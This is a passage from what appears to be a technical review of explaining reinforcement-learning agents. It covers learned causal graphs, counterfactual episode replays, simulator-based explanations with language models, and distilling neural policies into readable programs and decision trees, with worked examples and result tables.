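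Camera images have no named variables to test. Yu and colleagues mention earlier work by Volodin that learns a sparse graph over variables extracted from such inputs, but say it gives no insight into the agent's behaviour. Kekić and colleagues suggest first dividing images into objects or marking the regions that matter. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses no graph. Its world model generates a picture of what the scene should have looked like for the agent to do what the user expected. The user then has to spot the relevant difference between two pictures.

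### Recent learned graphs and tests on people

Zhang and colleagues replace the independence tests with a faster method. For each pair of variables, they fit an ensemble of regression trees that predicts the change in one variable from the other, which is the possible cause, and the remaining variables. They then compare the predictions when the possible cause is at its average and when it is one standard deviation higher. They draw an arrow only if the central 95% of the estimated effects lie on the same side of zero.

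They tested whether the action's causes in the learned graph were enough to predict what a trained agent would do. The table compares the results with those of a decision tree that could use every state variable. It also gives the time needed to build the graph with their method and with FCI, the faster of two methods based on independence tests.

| Task | Variables | Decision tree, % correct | Learned causal model, % correct | Seconds to build graph: theirs / FCI |
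|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 0.1 / 0.8 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 0.3 / 5.1 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 0.5 / 8.7 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 0.5 / 7.4 |

The causal model did better in three of the four tasks, but the test covered only cases in which the graph contained a cause for the action. Zhang and colleagues do not score the arrows against known causes, but the rules of MicroRTS allow a partial check. Bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units, yet raising the threshold from 90% to 95% removed the arrows from the agent's base to its workers and from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units. The rule, which Zhang and colleagues call conservative because they designed it to avoid false arrows, therefore discarded some correct ones. At 99%, it also removed the two arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units, which they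 use elsewhere to explain a production trade-off.

Other recent evaluations provide less evidence about agents. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that explanations from a learned causal model varied 82% less across similar states than random explanations, a very weak baseline. In *Causal Explanations Over Time*, Dhami and Kersting (2025) trace reasons back through several time steps using a causal model that may be learned. They demonstrate this on synthetic data and a 2D grid game.

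Few of these methods have been tested with people. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Kekić and colleagues report any such experiments. Singh and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 70 people watched an agent fail at fictional coffee recipes and had to identify what had changed in its surroundings. They report that the generated pictures significantly improved understanding, but their method has no causal graph, so the result does not show that learned causal graphs help.

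Zhang and colleagues tested a learned graph on eight experienced players of strategy games. Each player answered different questions with and without the graph. All eight answers were correct with it, compared with four of eight when players instead had earlier states and scores for the importance of each feature. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not design it for statistical comparison. One sample question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A player could answer that by following an arrow on the graph, without understanding anything about the agent.

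## Asking what would have happened otherwise

A user who asks why the delivery robot charged instead of setting off may want to know how the day would have gone if it had set off. The answer depends on how the world responds to the robot's actions, and it helps the user judge whether the robot made a mistake. The user may instead want to know what would have had to be different for the robot to set off, such as a fuller battery. That depends on the robot's policy, and knowing it helps the user get the robot moving. Most of the research on replaying recorded episodes concerns the first question.

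### Replaying a day with one action changed

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. A causal model contains noise, meaning influences that nobody recorded. The first step infers from the record what the noise was, or which values are likely. The second changes the action and keeps the noise the same. The third runs the model's equations again to compute the new outcome.

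When nobody knows whether there is a detour, a robot that skips charging on a low-battery day has a 50% chance of delivering the parcel. If the record shows that the robot passed a detour that day, the first step keeps the detour fixed, and the delivery is certain to fail in the replay without charging.

For a longer episode, a program infers the noise separately for each recorded step and reuses it in the replay. The replay matches the record exactly until the first changed action, so any later difference comes from that change, not from newly sampled noise.

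The robot's equations make this easy because they specify how a detour, a low battery and a decision to set off combine to cause a failure. A Markov decision process specifies only the probability of each next state, which does not determine what would have happened otherwise.

### Two causal models that no experiment can separate

Let X be an action, 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if it succeeds. Let U be the flip of a fair coin. Here are two possible equations for Y, where "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

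- Model A: Y := U
- Model B: Y := X xor U

In both models, the agent succeeds half the time whether we force X to be 0 or 1. More trials will not distinguish the models, because each trial tries only one action. But suppose the agent chose 0 and succeeded. In both models, the coin must have been 1. If the agent had chosen 1 instead, it would have succeeded under model A and failed under model B.

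The same problem arises with two drugs that each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same half or opposite halves, and a trial that gives each patient only one drug cannot show which.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the problem also arises when an action has more than two possible outcomes. They also prove that if we replay every recorded episode under a new policy, the average reward equals what the new policy would earn on fresh episodes. This holds for any causal model with the right transition probabilities, so a model can get the average right and still give the wrong answer for every single episode.

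### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag fill the gap with an assumption about how noise produces the next state:

- next state := the outcome j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j, given the state and the action. Each gⱼ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can generate as −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. Picking the outcome with the largest sum reproduces the probabilities exactly. Changing the action changes the values of p but not the values of g.

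Suppose the robot can take the main road or a canal path. The table gives the probabilities for each route, one possible set of noise values, and the resulting scores.

| | On time | Late | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by main road | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability by canal path | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise g | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Score by main road | −1.41 | −1.22 | **0.18** |
| Score by canal path | **−0.31** | −1.91 | −0.51 |

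The robot took the main road and failed. With this noise, it would have arrived on time by the canal path. But if the noise for "failed" had been 2.0, failure would have had the highest score on both routes. The noise isn't in the record, so a program samples many sets of noise values that fit the failure and counts the outcomes for the canal path. In this example, the robot would have arrived on time in half of them and failed in the other half. This failure rate is higher than the 20% for a new trip by the canal path because the failure on the main road is evidence that the noise favored failure that day.

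The 50% follows from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. In a replay, outcome i can change to outcome j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. The canal path triples the chance of being on time and halves the chance of each of the other two outcomes, so any day that fails by the canal path would also have failed by the main road. Out of 100 days, 20 fail by the canal path and 40 by the main road, so half of the main-road failures would also have happened by the canal path.

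For the coin, stability selects model A because neither action favours either outcome. When there are two actions and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an assumption from epidemiology that an action which raises the overall success rate never turns a success into a failure. This is reasonable for some treatments but wrong for a drug that cures many patients and harms a few. Oberst and Sontag say that such assumptions cannot be tested with data.

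They demonstrated the model on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and deliberately built a fault into the example. They used a good policy to treat 1,000 patients, hid blood glucose and diabetes from the resulting data, and then learned a transition model and a new policy from it. Over 100 repetitions, the learned model predicted an average reward of 0.81 for the new policy, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge. The new policy's true average was −0.27, compared with 0.31 for the original policy.

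The replays were just as optimistic on average, but they identified particular patients. About 10% of the recorded patients had died but, according to the replays, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the replay predicted a quick discharge. A doctor with the full chart could see the mistake. The false counterfactual was useful because it exposed what the learned model had left out.

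### Searching for better actions

Someone has to propose the alternative actions for a replay. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) describes a program that searches for them. Given a recorded episode, it changes at most k actions and finds the changes that would have improved the expected outcome most.

The program works backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still allowed. At each step it compares two options:

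- keep the recorded action: its reward + the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c)
- switch to the best other action: its reward + the expected value of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Here s′ is the next state, and its probabilities come from the Gumbel-max replay. h(s, r, c) is the larger value, and when c is 0 only the first option remains. This avoids listing every possible sequence. The result is a policy for the replayed episode, so the suggested changes can depend on how the replay unfolds, and one episode may yield several explanations.

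Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for each session. Changing the themes of up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome only modestly for most patients, and by more than 3% for a fifth of the patients.

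For one patient the expected gain was 9.5%. The suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the first when the depression began to worsen after a partial recovery. The program mostly replaced sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because patients with severe symptoms find sessions on thought patterns very hard.

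The psychologist's opinion is encouraging, but it concerns one patient. Therapists chose the themes after seeing their patients, and a five-level score leaves out much of what they saw. Anything the score leaves out that influenced both the choice of theme and the recovery is a hidden common cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of the explanations depends crucially on the causal model they assumed, and they did not test the explanations on therapists. The search can identify a session that affected the outcome, but it cannot explain why the therapist chose that session's theme. The same is true when the decision-maker is a trained agent.

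### How much remains without the assumptions

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, consider every causal model that fits the transition probabilities and compute the lowest and highest answers among them. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, given the action taken. Let q be the probability of the outcome we are asking about, given the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between:

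- lowest: (q − (1 − p)) / p, or 0 if this is negative
- highest: q / p, or 1 if this is larger

For the coin, p and q are both 0.5, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 1. For the robot that failed on the main road, the chance that it would have arrived on time by the canal path also ranges from 0 to 1, and the chance that it would have failed there ranges from 0 to 0.5. The transition probabilities therefore don't narrow the answer to the main question at all, and the 50% came from the assumption of stability.

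The gap narrows as the world becomes more predictable. If p and q are both 0.9, the lowest value is 0.89. In a grid-navigation task, the bounds without assumptions were 0.10 wide on average when moves were fairly reliable and 0.65 wide when they were much more random.

Lally and colleagues also argue that stability is not enough. In their example, an action has three possible outcomes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second one occurs. Under an alternative action, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability rules nothing out here, and the Gumbel-max model raises the third outcome's probability from 0.6 to 0.65. They find it odd for an outcome that could have happened but didn't to become more likely in hindsight. They therefore add an assumption, also called monotonicity, that rules this out and also prevents the observed outcome from becoming less likely. It fixes the third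 outcome's probability at 0.6. This may be a better intuition, but no experiment can test it either. In the random version of the grid task, the two assumptions together reduced the average width only from 0.65 to 0.55.

With these bounds, a program can choose actions that do well even under the least favourable causal model. In the sepsis simulator, this robust policy had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy from the Gumbel-max model. The robust policy could not have done worse on this measure, because the program had optimised it directly, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of causal model. In a separate comparison of average rewards, the Gumbel-max policy did better on one of the three recorded sepsis episodes.

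The transition probabilities are usually estimates too. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows for errors in both the probabilities and the causal model. It keeps the assumptions of stability and monotonicity, and looks for the fewest action changes that would have reached a given expected reward in every remaining case. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed.

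In one episode, an agent crossing a grid ended in a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but the agent never reached the goal. Changing two actions let it reach the goal in more than 60% of replays. Which actions are to blame therefore depends on whether the user compares the fire with surviving or with reaching the goal, just as a contrastive explanation depends on its foil.

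### What the scene should have looked like

The second question is about a different state, not a different action. Madumal and colleagues use their distal model to answer it by changing one number so that it crosses a boundary in a decision tree, which does not work for an agent that receives only images. Singh and colleagues instead train a network to generate the earlier scene.

Singh and colleagues' agent uses DreamerV3, a method that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. The world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code from the history and the action. They add a reverse world model, which predicts each code from the one that follows it and the action between them. They train it on the same recorded experience, with time reversed and the rewards removed.

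To produce an explanation, the system starts with the action the user expected. The forward model predicts the scene this action would have led to, and the reverse model predicts the scene that should have come before that one. A decoder then turns the code for this earlier scene into a picture. In an imagined example, a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because of its colour. A picture with a pallet of another colour would show the user what to change.

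It isn't obvious that this picture describes the policy. The reverse model learns which scenes usually came before a given action and result. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier scene is proportional to a product of three terms:

- how often the scene occurred × how often the agent took the action there × how likely the action was to produce the later scene

The policy affects the second term directly and the first through the places it leads the agent. But the training data also include actions from earlier, less skilled versions of the policy. A scene can also be typical without being the reason for an action. For the robot that charges because it is evening, the picture would probably show a morning with a full battery, and the user could not tell whether the time of day or the battery level mattered.

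A direct test would be to give the generated picture to the policy and see whether it chooses the expected action. Singh and colleagues do not report such a test; their study with 70 people tested users' understanding instead. They also warn that the reverse model may predict poorly for scenes unlike those the agent usually encountered in training.

### Several agents in one simulator

When several agents interact, changing one agent's behaviour changes what the others do. If a car had stayed in its lane, the car behind it might have braked, so a replay that kept the other vehicles on their recorded paths would be misleading. A simulator can handle this by letting every agent react to the change.

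Simulation can also help select causes. A program changes one factor, runs the scene again and checks whether the agent still takes the same action. Suppose a car changes lanes in 90 of 100 simulations, but in only 10 of 100 when the vehicle beside it does not merge. The merge is then a major cause of the lane change. If removing a third vehicle leaves the number near 90, the explanation can omit that vehicle. CEMA, the system in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), identifies the most important causes with a probabilistic model that simulates events, but such a model is not always available.

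Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model choose what to simulate. Their system, AXIS, gives the language model a description of the scene and the user's question. The language model can then send four kinds of query to the simulator:

- WHATIF makes an agent perform a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time
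- REMOVE takes an agent out of the scene
- ADD puts in a new agent with a start and a goal
- WHAT asks for an agent's state or action at a given time

The simulator returns the new movements, manoeuvres and rewards as text, and the language model writes a provisional explanation. These steps repeat until the language model ends the process, for at most ten rounds, and the model then writes a final explanation. In one scenario, vehicle 0 moves into the left lane while vehicle 1 merges. The explanation from the language model DeepSeek-R1 cited two simulations in which vehicle 0 stayed in its lane, one where vehicle 1 did not merge and one where vehicle 1 was absent.

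These queries cover both of this section's questions. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane shows what would have happened if it had. Removing vehicle 1 shows whether vehicle 0 would have acted differently, and because the simulator runs vehicle 0's own decision rule, the result describes the agent itself rather than an imitation. However, AXIS simulates forward from an earlier state without inferring the noise in the recorded episode, so in a random environment the new run may differ from the record by chance alone.

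### What AXIS gained, and who judged it

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, using five language models to write the explanations. Planning algorithms steered the vehicles, rather than policies learned by reinforcement learning. The baseline was the same language model without a simulator.

Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations, with no human judges. It scored each explanation for correctness by comparing it with one written by an expert, and rated how satisfying, complete, detailed and trustworthy it seemed. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action, choosing each from four options. The table shows the scores without and with AXIS.

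| Language model | Preference (1–5) | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted, % | Next action predicted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

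Correctness rose for all five language models, and goal prediction improved for four. Next-action prediction improved for two and got worse for three. Without any explanation, Claude predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. Explanations from two of the five AXIS versions lowered its accuracy on next actions below that 53%.

The gains are smaller than they appear from the headline figures. Gyevnár and colleagues report an improvement of at least 7.7% in correctness, but this is relative to the baseline score, and the smallest gain is 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test of 22 questions. If so, the rise from 59% to 73% is three more correct answers. The standard errors are about 10 or 11 percentage points, nearly as large as most of the gains.

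The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, and the researchers counted the one with the best combination of preference and correctness scores from Claude, while the baseline produced a single explanation. Picking the best of several attempts would raise the scores even if the simulations added nothing. The researchers also used three of the ten test scenarios to decide what information to include in the prompts.

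Claude's ratings may not match those of human readers either. It often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that Gyevnár and colleagues say people may find unnecessary. They plan to compare its scores with people's.

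## Rewriting a trained network as a program

A programmatic policy expresses an agent's whole rule as code, whereas replaying an episode or removing a car from a scene explains one decision at a time. Researchers often obtain such a policy by distilling a trained neural network, which here means searching for a short program that chooses similar actions.

A trained network makes it easier to search for a good program. Reward depends on a long series of actions, and changing one number in a racing program can turn a fast lap into a crash, so reward alone gives little guidance about which change to try next. The network supplies a target action for every state, and a computer can score a candidate program against these targets without running it in the simulator.

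### A language, a sketch and a teacher

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues applied this idea to TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At each step the policy reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

The researchers first defined a domain-specific language, a small programming language that fixes which operations and conditions a policy may use. It has numbers, variables, arithmetic, comparisons and if-statements, plus two operations on the history of sensor readings. "Peek" returns a single reading, such as the latest, and "fold" combines a run of readings, for example by adding them up. A policy in this language can therefore respond to the recent past as well as the present.

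The language permits far too many programs to search, so the researchers also wrote a sketch, a partly filled template that every candidate must fit. Their sketch for TORCS allows only PID controllers joined by if-statements. A PID controller is a standard engineering method for keeping a quantity near a target. It adds up three terms, each multiplied by its own weight:

- proportional: the gap between the target and the latest reading
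- integral: the sum of the recent gaps
- derivative: the change between the last two readings

The search has to find the sensors, the targets, the weights and the conditions for switching from one controller to another. It looks for the program with the smallest distance from the network:

- distance = the sum, over all histories h in a set H, of ‖program(h) − network(h)‖

If the network's output for some history is 0.5 and the program's is 0.3, that history adds 0.2 to the distance between them. In each round, the search lists templates that resemble the current program, starting with short ones, and tunes the numbers in them. It keeps the resulting program that is closest to the network. The new program then drives a lap, and the search ends when the reward stops improving. Verma and colleagues call this method neurally directed program search.

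If H contained only recordings of the network's own laps, it would cover only situations that a good driver gets into. A candidate program that drifts towards a wall would soon meet readings for which H has no correct action. After each round, the researchers therefore record the readings from the program's lap, compute the network's action for each one and add these pairs to H. The idea comes from DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an imitation algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, and later distillation methods also use it.

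### Reading the racing program

Verma and colleagues published the acceleration program that the search found on a track called Aalborg. It prints the same formula in both branches with different targets. With the shared part written only once, it reads:

```
if position is between -0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 * (target - latest RPM)
             +  0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over the last 5 readings)
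             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - latest RPM)
```

The first line checks the car's position across the track, where 0 is the centre line and readings normally lie between −1 and 1. The condition sets a target for engine speed (RPM), which runs from 0 to 1. The last three lines are the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

Suppose the car is on the centre line and the last five RPM readings were all 0.40. The target is 0.44, so every gap is 0.04:

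- proportional: 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.1588
- integral: 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.002
- derivative: 48.79 × 0 = 0

The program outputs 0.1608, a gentle push on the accelerator. If the car were further from the centre, the target would be 0.40, and the three terms and the output would all be zero.

Suppose the engine speed had been steady at 0.39 and has just risen to 0.40. On the centre line, the derivative term is 48.79 × (0.39 − 0.40) = −0.49, which brings the total down to about −0.33. A change of 0.01 between two readings affects the total as much as a gap of 0.12 from the target. The program therefore holds the engine near a fixed speed and strongly resists sudden changes.

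The if-statement has very little effect. Both branches use the same weights, so all it does is add 0.1608 to the output when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line. A car that spent equal time at every position across the track would meet this condition in one reading out of a thousand, although a car that steers towards the centre will meet it more often.

The steering program for the same track is a single PID controller that keeps the position near 0, so the complete driver uses 2 of the 29 sensors. Neither measures the road ahead, so the car cannot slow down before it reaches a bend. This may be why the target engine speeds are lower on Aalborg, the harder of the two tracks the researchers used, than on CG-Speedway-1, where they are 0.64 and 0.60.

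### What the search needed and what it lost

The table compares lap times for the network, the program and versions of the search with one part removed. The search had twelve hours to find a program that could finish the race.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
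| Without the network as a guide | 2:07.09 | none found |
| Without the added histories | none found | none found |
| Without the sketch | none found | none found |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but it finished races on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed.

Removing the if-statements slowed laps on CG-Speedway-1 by only 0.04 seconds. Verma and colleagues treat lap times less than a second apart as equivalent, since different starting positions can produce such differences. The published acceleration program for that track opens with an if-statement that applies only within 0.0001 of the centre line. The lap times suggest that a reader would be wrong to think this condition important to the strategy, though Verma and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. On Aalborg, the if-statements shortened laps by about six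 seconds.

The search's failure without a sketch limits what one can learn from the program. People had decided before the search began that the policy would be a set of PID controllers, so one can learn nothing about how the network drives from the program's form. The search determined only the sensors, conditions and numbers.

The program also drives quite differently from the network. Its steering actions had a standard deviation of 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1, compared with 0.60 for the network, and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.90. Verma and colleagues used the network to guide the search and kept the program that earned the most reward, rather than aiming for a perfect match. The program is a readable replacement for the network, but its rules are a poor guide to how the network steers.

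### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

The distance in Verma and colleagues' search counts a given steering error equally on an empty straight and beside a wall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, weight errors by what they could cost. Their algorithm, VIPER, turns a network into a decision tree, a set of nested if-statements that each compare one number with a threshold. It repeats four steps:

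1. Run the latest tree, or the network itself in the first round, and record the states it reaches.
2. Compute the network's action in each state, and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, in which states with a higher weight appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER returns the best of the trees. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are DAgger, and step 3 is new. The weight of a state is the difference between its value and the value of the worst action there, according to the network:

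- weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Suppose the delivery robot must turn left or right in two places. In a corridor, turning left is slightly shorter, and the Q values are 10 for left and 9 for right. At the top of a staircase, the robot falls if it turns left, and the Q values are 0 for left and 8 for right. The weights are 10 − 9 = 1 for the corridor and 8 − 0 = 8 for the stairs.

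The records contain the corridor 80 times and the stairs 20 times. Suppose also that the tree may have only one leaf, so it must turn the same way in both places. Always turning left disagrees with the network in 20 records, and always turning right disagrees in 80, so a tree that minimises the number of disagreements turns left and falls down the stairs. With the weights, the total disagreement is 20 × 8 = 160 for turning left and 80 × 1 = 80 for turning right, so VIPER's tree turns right.

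Bastani and colleagues justify the weights mathematically. When a student policy takes an action in place of the network's, it loses V(s) − Q(s, student's action) in that state. They prove that these losses, added up over the states the student visits, equal the network's expected reward minus the student's. VIPER weights each state by the largest possible loss there. With two actions, this is exactly the loss from choosing the wrong one, but with more actions, a slightly inferior choice gets the same weight as a much worse one.

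Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which counting disagreements with the network ranks two policies in the wrong order. One policy chooses the network's action in every state except one and earns nothing, while the other disagrees with the network almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. The count treats all disagreements equally, but a single one can affect the reward more than all the others combined.

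The formal guarantee for weighted imitation requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so VIPER is a heuristic. Some networks output only action probabilities and no Q values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead, so the weight depends on how much more probable the most likely action is than the least likely one. This may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose.

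In the Atari game Pong, weighting made the trees much smaller. With it, VIPER earned the perfect score of 21 using a tree of 769 nodes, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the sizes were 127 and 3,459. The original network took the screen image as input, while the trees took a few numbers describing the ball and the paddle.

A tree of 769 nodes is too large for a person to take in as a whole, but it is small for a computer that has to prove properties of it, and such proofs were the main reason Bastani and colleagues wanted trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

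### Alternating between network and program

The methods so far finish training the network before searching for a program. If the network's skill depends on something the language cannot express, the program loses that skill. A poor network also gives the search poor guidance. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems with PROPEL, which alternates between a program and a network.

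PROPEL starts with a program π and adds a small correction from a neural network f:

- combined policy(s) = π(s) + λ × f(s)

Here λ is a small positive number. If the program outputs 0.16, the network outputs 0.5, and λ is 0.1, the combined output is 0.21. PROPEL keeps the program fixed and trains the network by ordinary reinforcement learning until the combined policy earns more reward. It then searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy, again adding data from states the program reaches. It discards the old correction and begins the next round from the new program.

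Because the correction is small, the teacher stays close to what the language can express. The researchers prove that errors from imperfect imitation do not build up from round to round if the expected cost is a convex function of the policy.

PROPEL was tested on five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds per track. The table shows the median lap time in seconds. "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs ended in a crash.

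| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 312.92 | 322.59 | 244.19 | 340.29 | 402.89 |
| Neural network | 78.82 | 89.71 | 101.06 | crashed | crashed |
| Program, single distillation | 108.25 | 126.80 | 163.25 | crashed | crashed |
| Program, PROPEL | 93.67 | 119.17 | 147.28 | 124.58 | 256.59 |
| Tree, single distillation (VIPER) | 83.60 | 87.53 | 110.57 | crashed | crashed |
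| Tree, PROPEL | 78.33 | 79.39 | 109.83 | 118.80 | 236.01 |

On the first three tracks, PROPEL's programs were 6% to 13% faster than programs from a single distillation. On the last two, Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, PROPEL's programs crashed in 16% of runs on each track. The network crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, and the programs and trees from a single distillation of it crashed at the same rates.

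Some of this reliability comes from the hand-written starting program, which was slow but never crashed on any track. When the researchers started PROPEL from trained networks instead, the resulting agents failed on several tracks. The comparison therefore reflects the benefits of both alternating and starting from a safe program.

PROPEL's program for acceleration has the same form as the earlier one. It uses position and engine speed, with a target of 0.45 within 0.011 of the centre line and 0.39 elsewhere. This program is the final agent, not a surrogate, because PROPEL uses networks only to correct a program and keeps none of them at the end.

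### Testing several features at once

A decision tree that tests one number at a time needs many branches for some simple rules. For example, a Pong policy might move the paddle up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle. If the ball and the paddle can each be at ten heights, a tree that compares each height separately with fixed thresholds needs at least 19 leaves to get all 100 combinations right, while a tree that can test "ball height − paddle height > 0" needs only two leaves.

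*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which builds trees with such tests. It adds the difference between every pair of features to the data, then fits an ordinary decision tree with a limit on the number of leaves. Like VIPER, it collects data from the states that its own trees reach. It fits ten trees, keeps the one that earns the most reward and converts it into nested if-statements in Python, which people can edit.

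The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. The researchers describe the game Seaquest with 172 features, mostly positions of objects, which make 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down. In Seaquest this leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, INTERPRETER ran out of memory in the games with the most features.

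With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games. INTERPRETER failed to match the network in Tennis. Without the difference tests, even large trees scored far below the networks. In simulated robot tasks, INTERPRETER matched the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper.

Kohler and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage of VIPER's weights. In the original Atari Pong, trees of the same size scored about the same on average with and without them. They suggest that the networks' Q values may have been inaccurate, that difference tests may change the comparison, or that limiting the number of leaves may have a different effect from limiting depth. Their formula for the weights also uses an average of Q over the actions instead of V, so the two studies may have tested slightly different weights. The tenfold reduction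 in Pong may therefore not carry over to other setups.

One example tests INTERPRETER on a known policy, an expert's rule for fertilising maize that applies 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. INTERPRETER's program reproduced all of the expert's decisions in a crop simulator, but its conditions compare quantities such as "nitrogen minus days since planting" and "nitrogen minus biomass" with thresholds. An agronomist agreed that the features the program relies on make sense, but a reader could not recover the expert's simple schedule from the program's text without working through the crop's growth.

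### How much return the programs lose

The table compares the average return (total reward per episode) of networks and the programs distilled from them. A higher return is better in every row, including those with negative numbers.

| Task | Distillation method | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Program search | 197.5 | 183.2 |
| MountainCar | Program search | −84.7 | −108.1 |
| Acrobot | Program search | −63.2 | −84.2 |
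| CartPole, moving to the right | VIPER, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | VIPER, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah | VIPER, 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The results of program search depend on how the search tunes the numbers in a program. The figures above come from a constraint solver, which suits tasks with a few discrete actions. The CartPole program earned only 143.2 when the search used Bayesian optimisation, the method Verma and colleagues used for the racing car. Part of the loss therefore comes from the search, and a short program that performs better may well exist. The HalfCheetah tree lost only 4%, but it has more than twelve times as many nodes as the Pong tree.

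These figures come from a few chosen tasks with different networks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilling networks into roughly 40,000 policies, which they also used to measure readability. The distilled policies almost always matched the network's return in classic control tasks such as CartPole, but on average they fell short in simulated robot tasks and in Atari games described by object positions. The researchers present these losses in plots and words and give no overall percentage.

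The lower average in Atari is compatible with INTERPRETER's success in six of eight games, because the average covers many kinds and sizes of policy, including those that fail, while INTERPRETER's result is for its larger trees in selected games. The best result matters more to someone who needs one readable policy for one task, though the average is a better guide to what to expect before trying.

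Return is also a poor measure of how closely a program imitates its network. In classic control, some of INTERPRETER's trees achieved higher returns than the networks they came from. Such a tree must choose different actions from its network in at least some states, and researchers who select programs by return will favour such differences.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) illustrates the trade-off on a pendulum that the agent must swing upright. The search works by replacing parts of the current program with other short expressions. After four rounds, it found this rule for the torque:

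- torque = x₁ × cos(exp(sign(x₃ − 1 + exp(x₂)²)))

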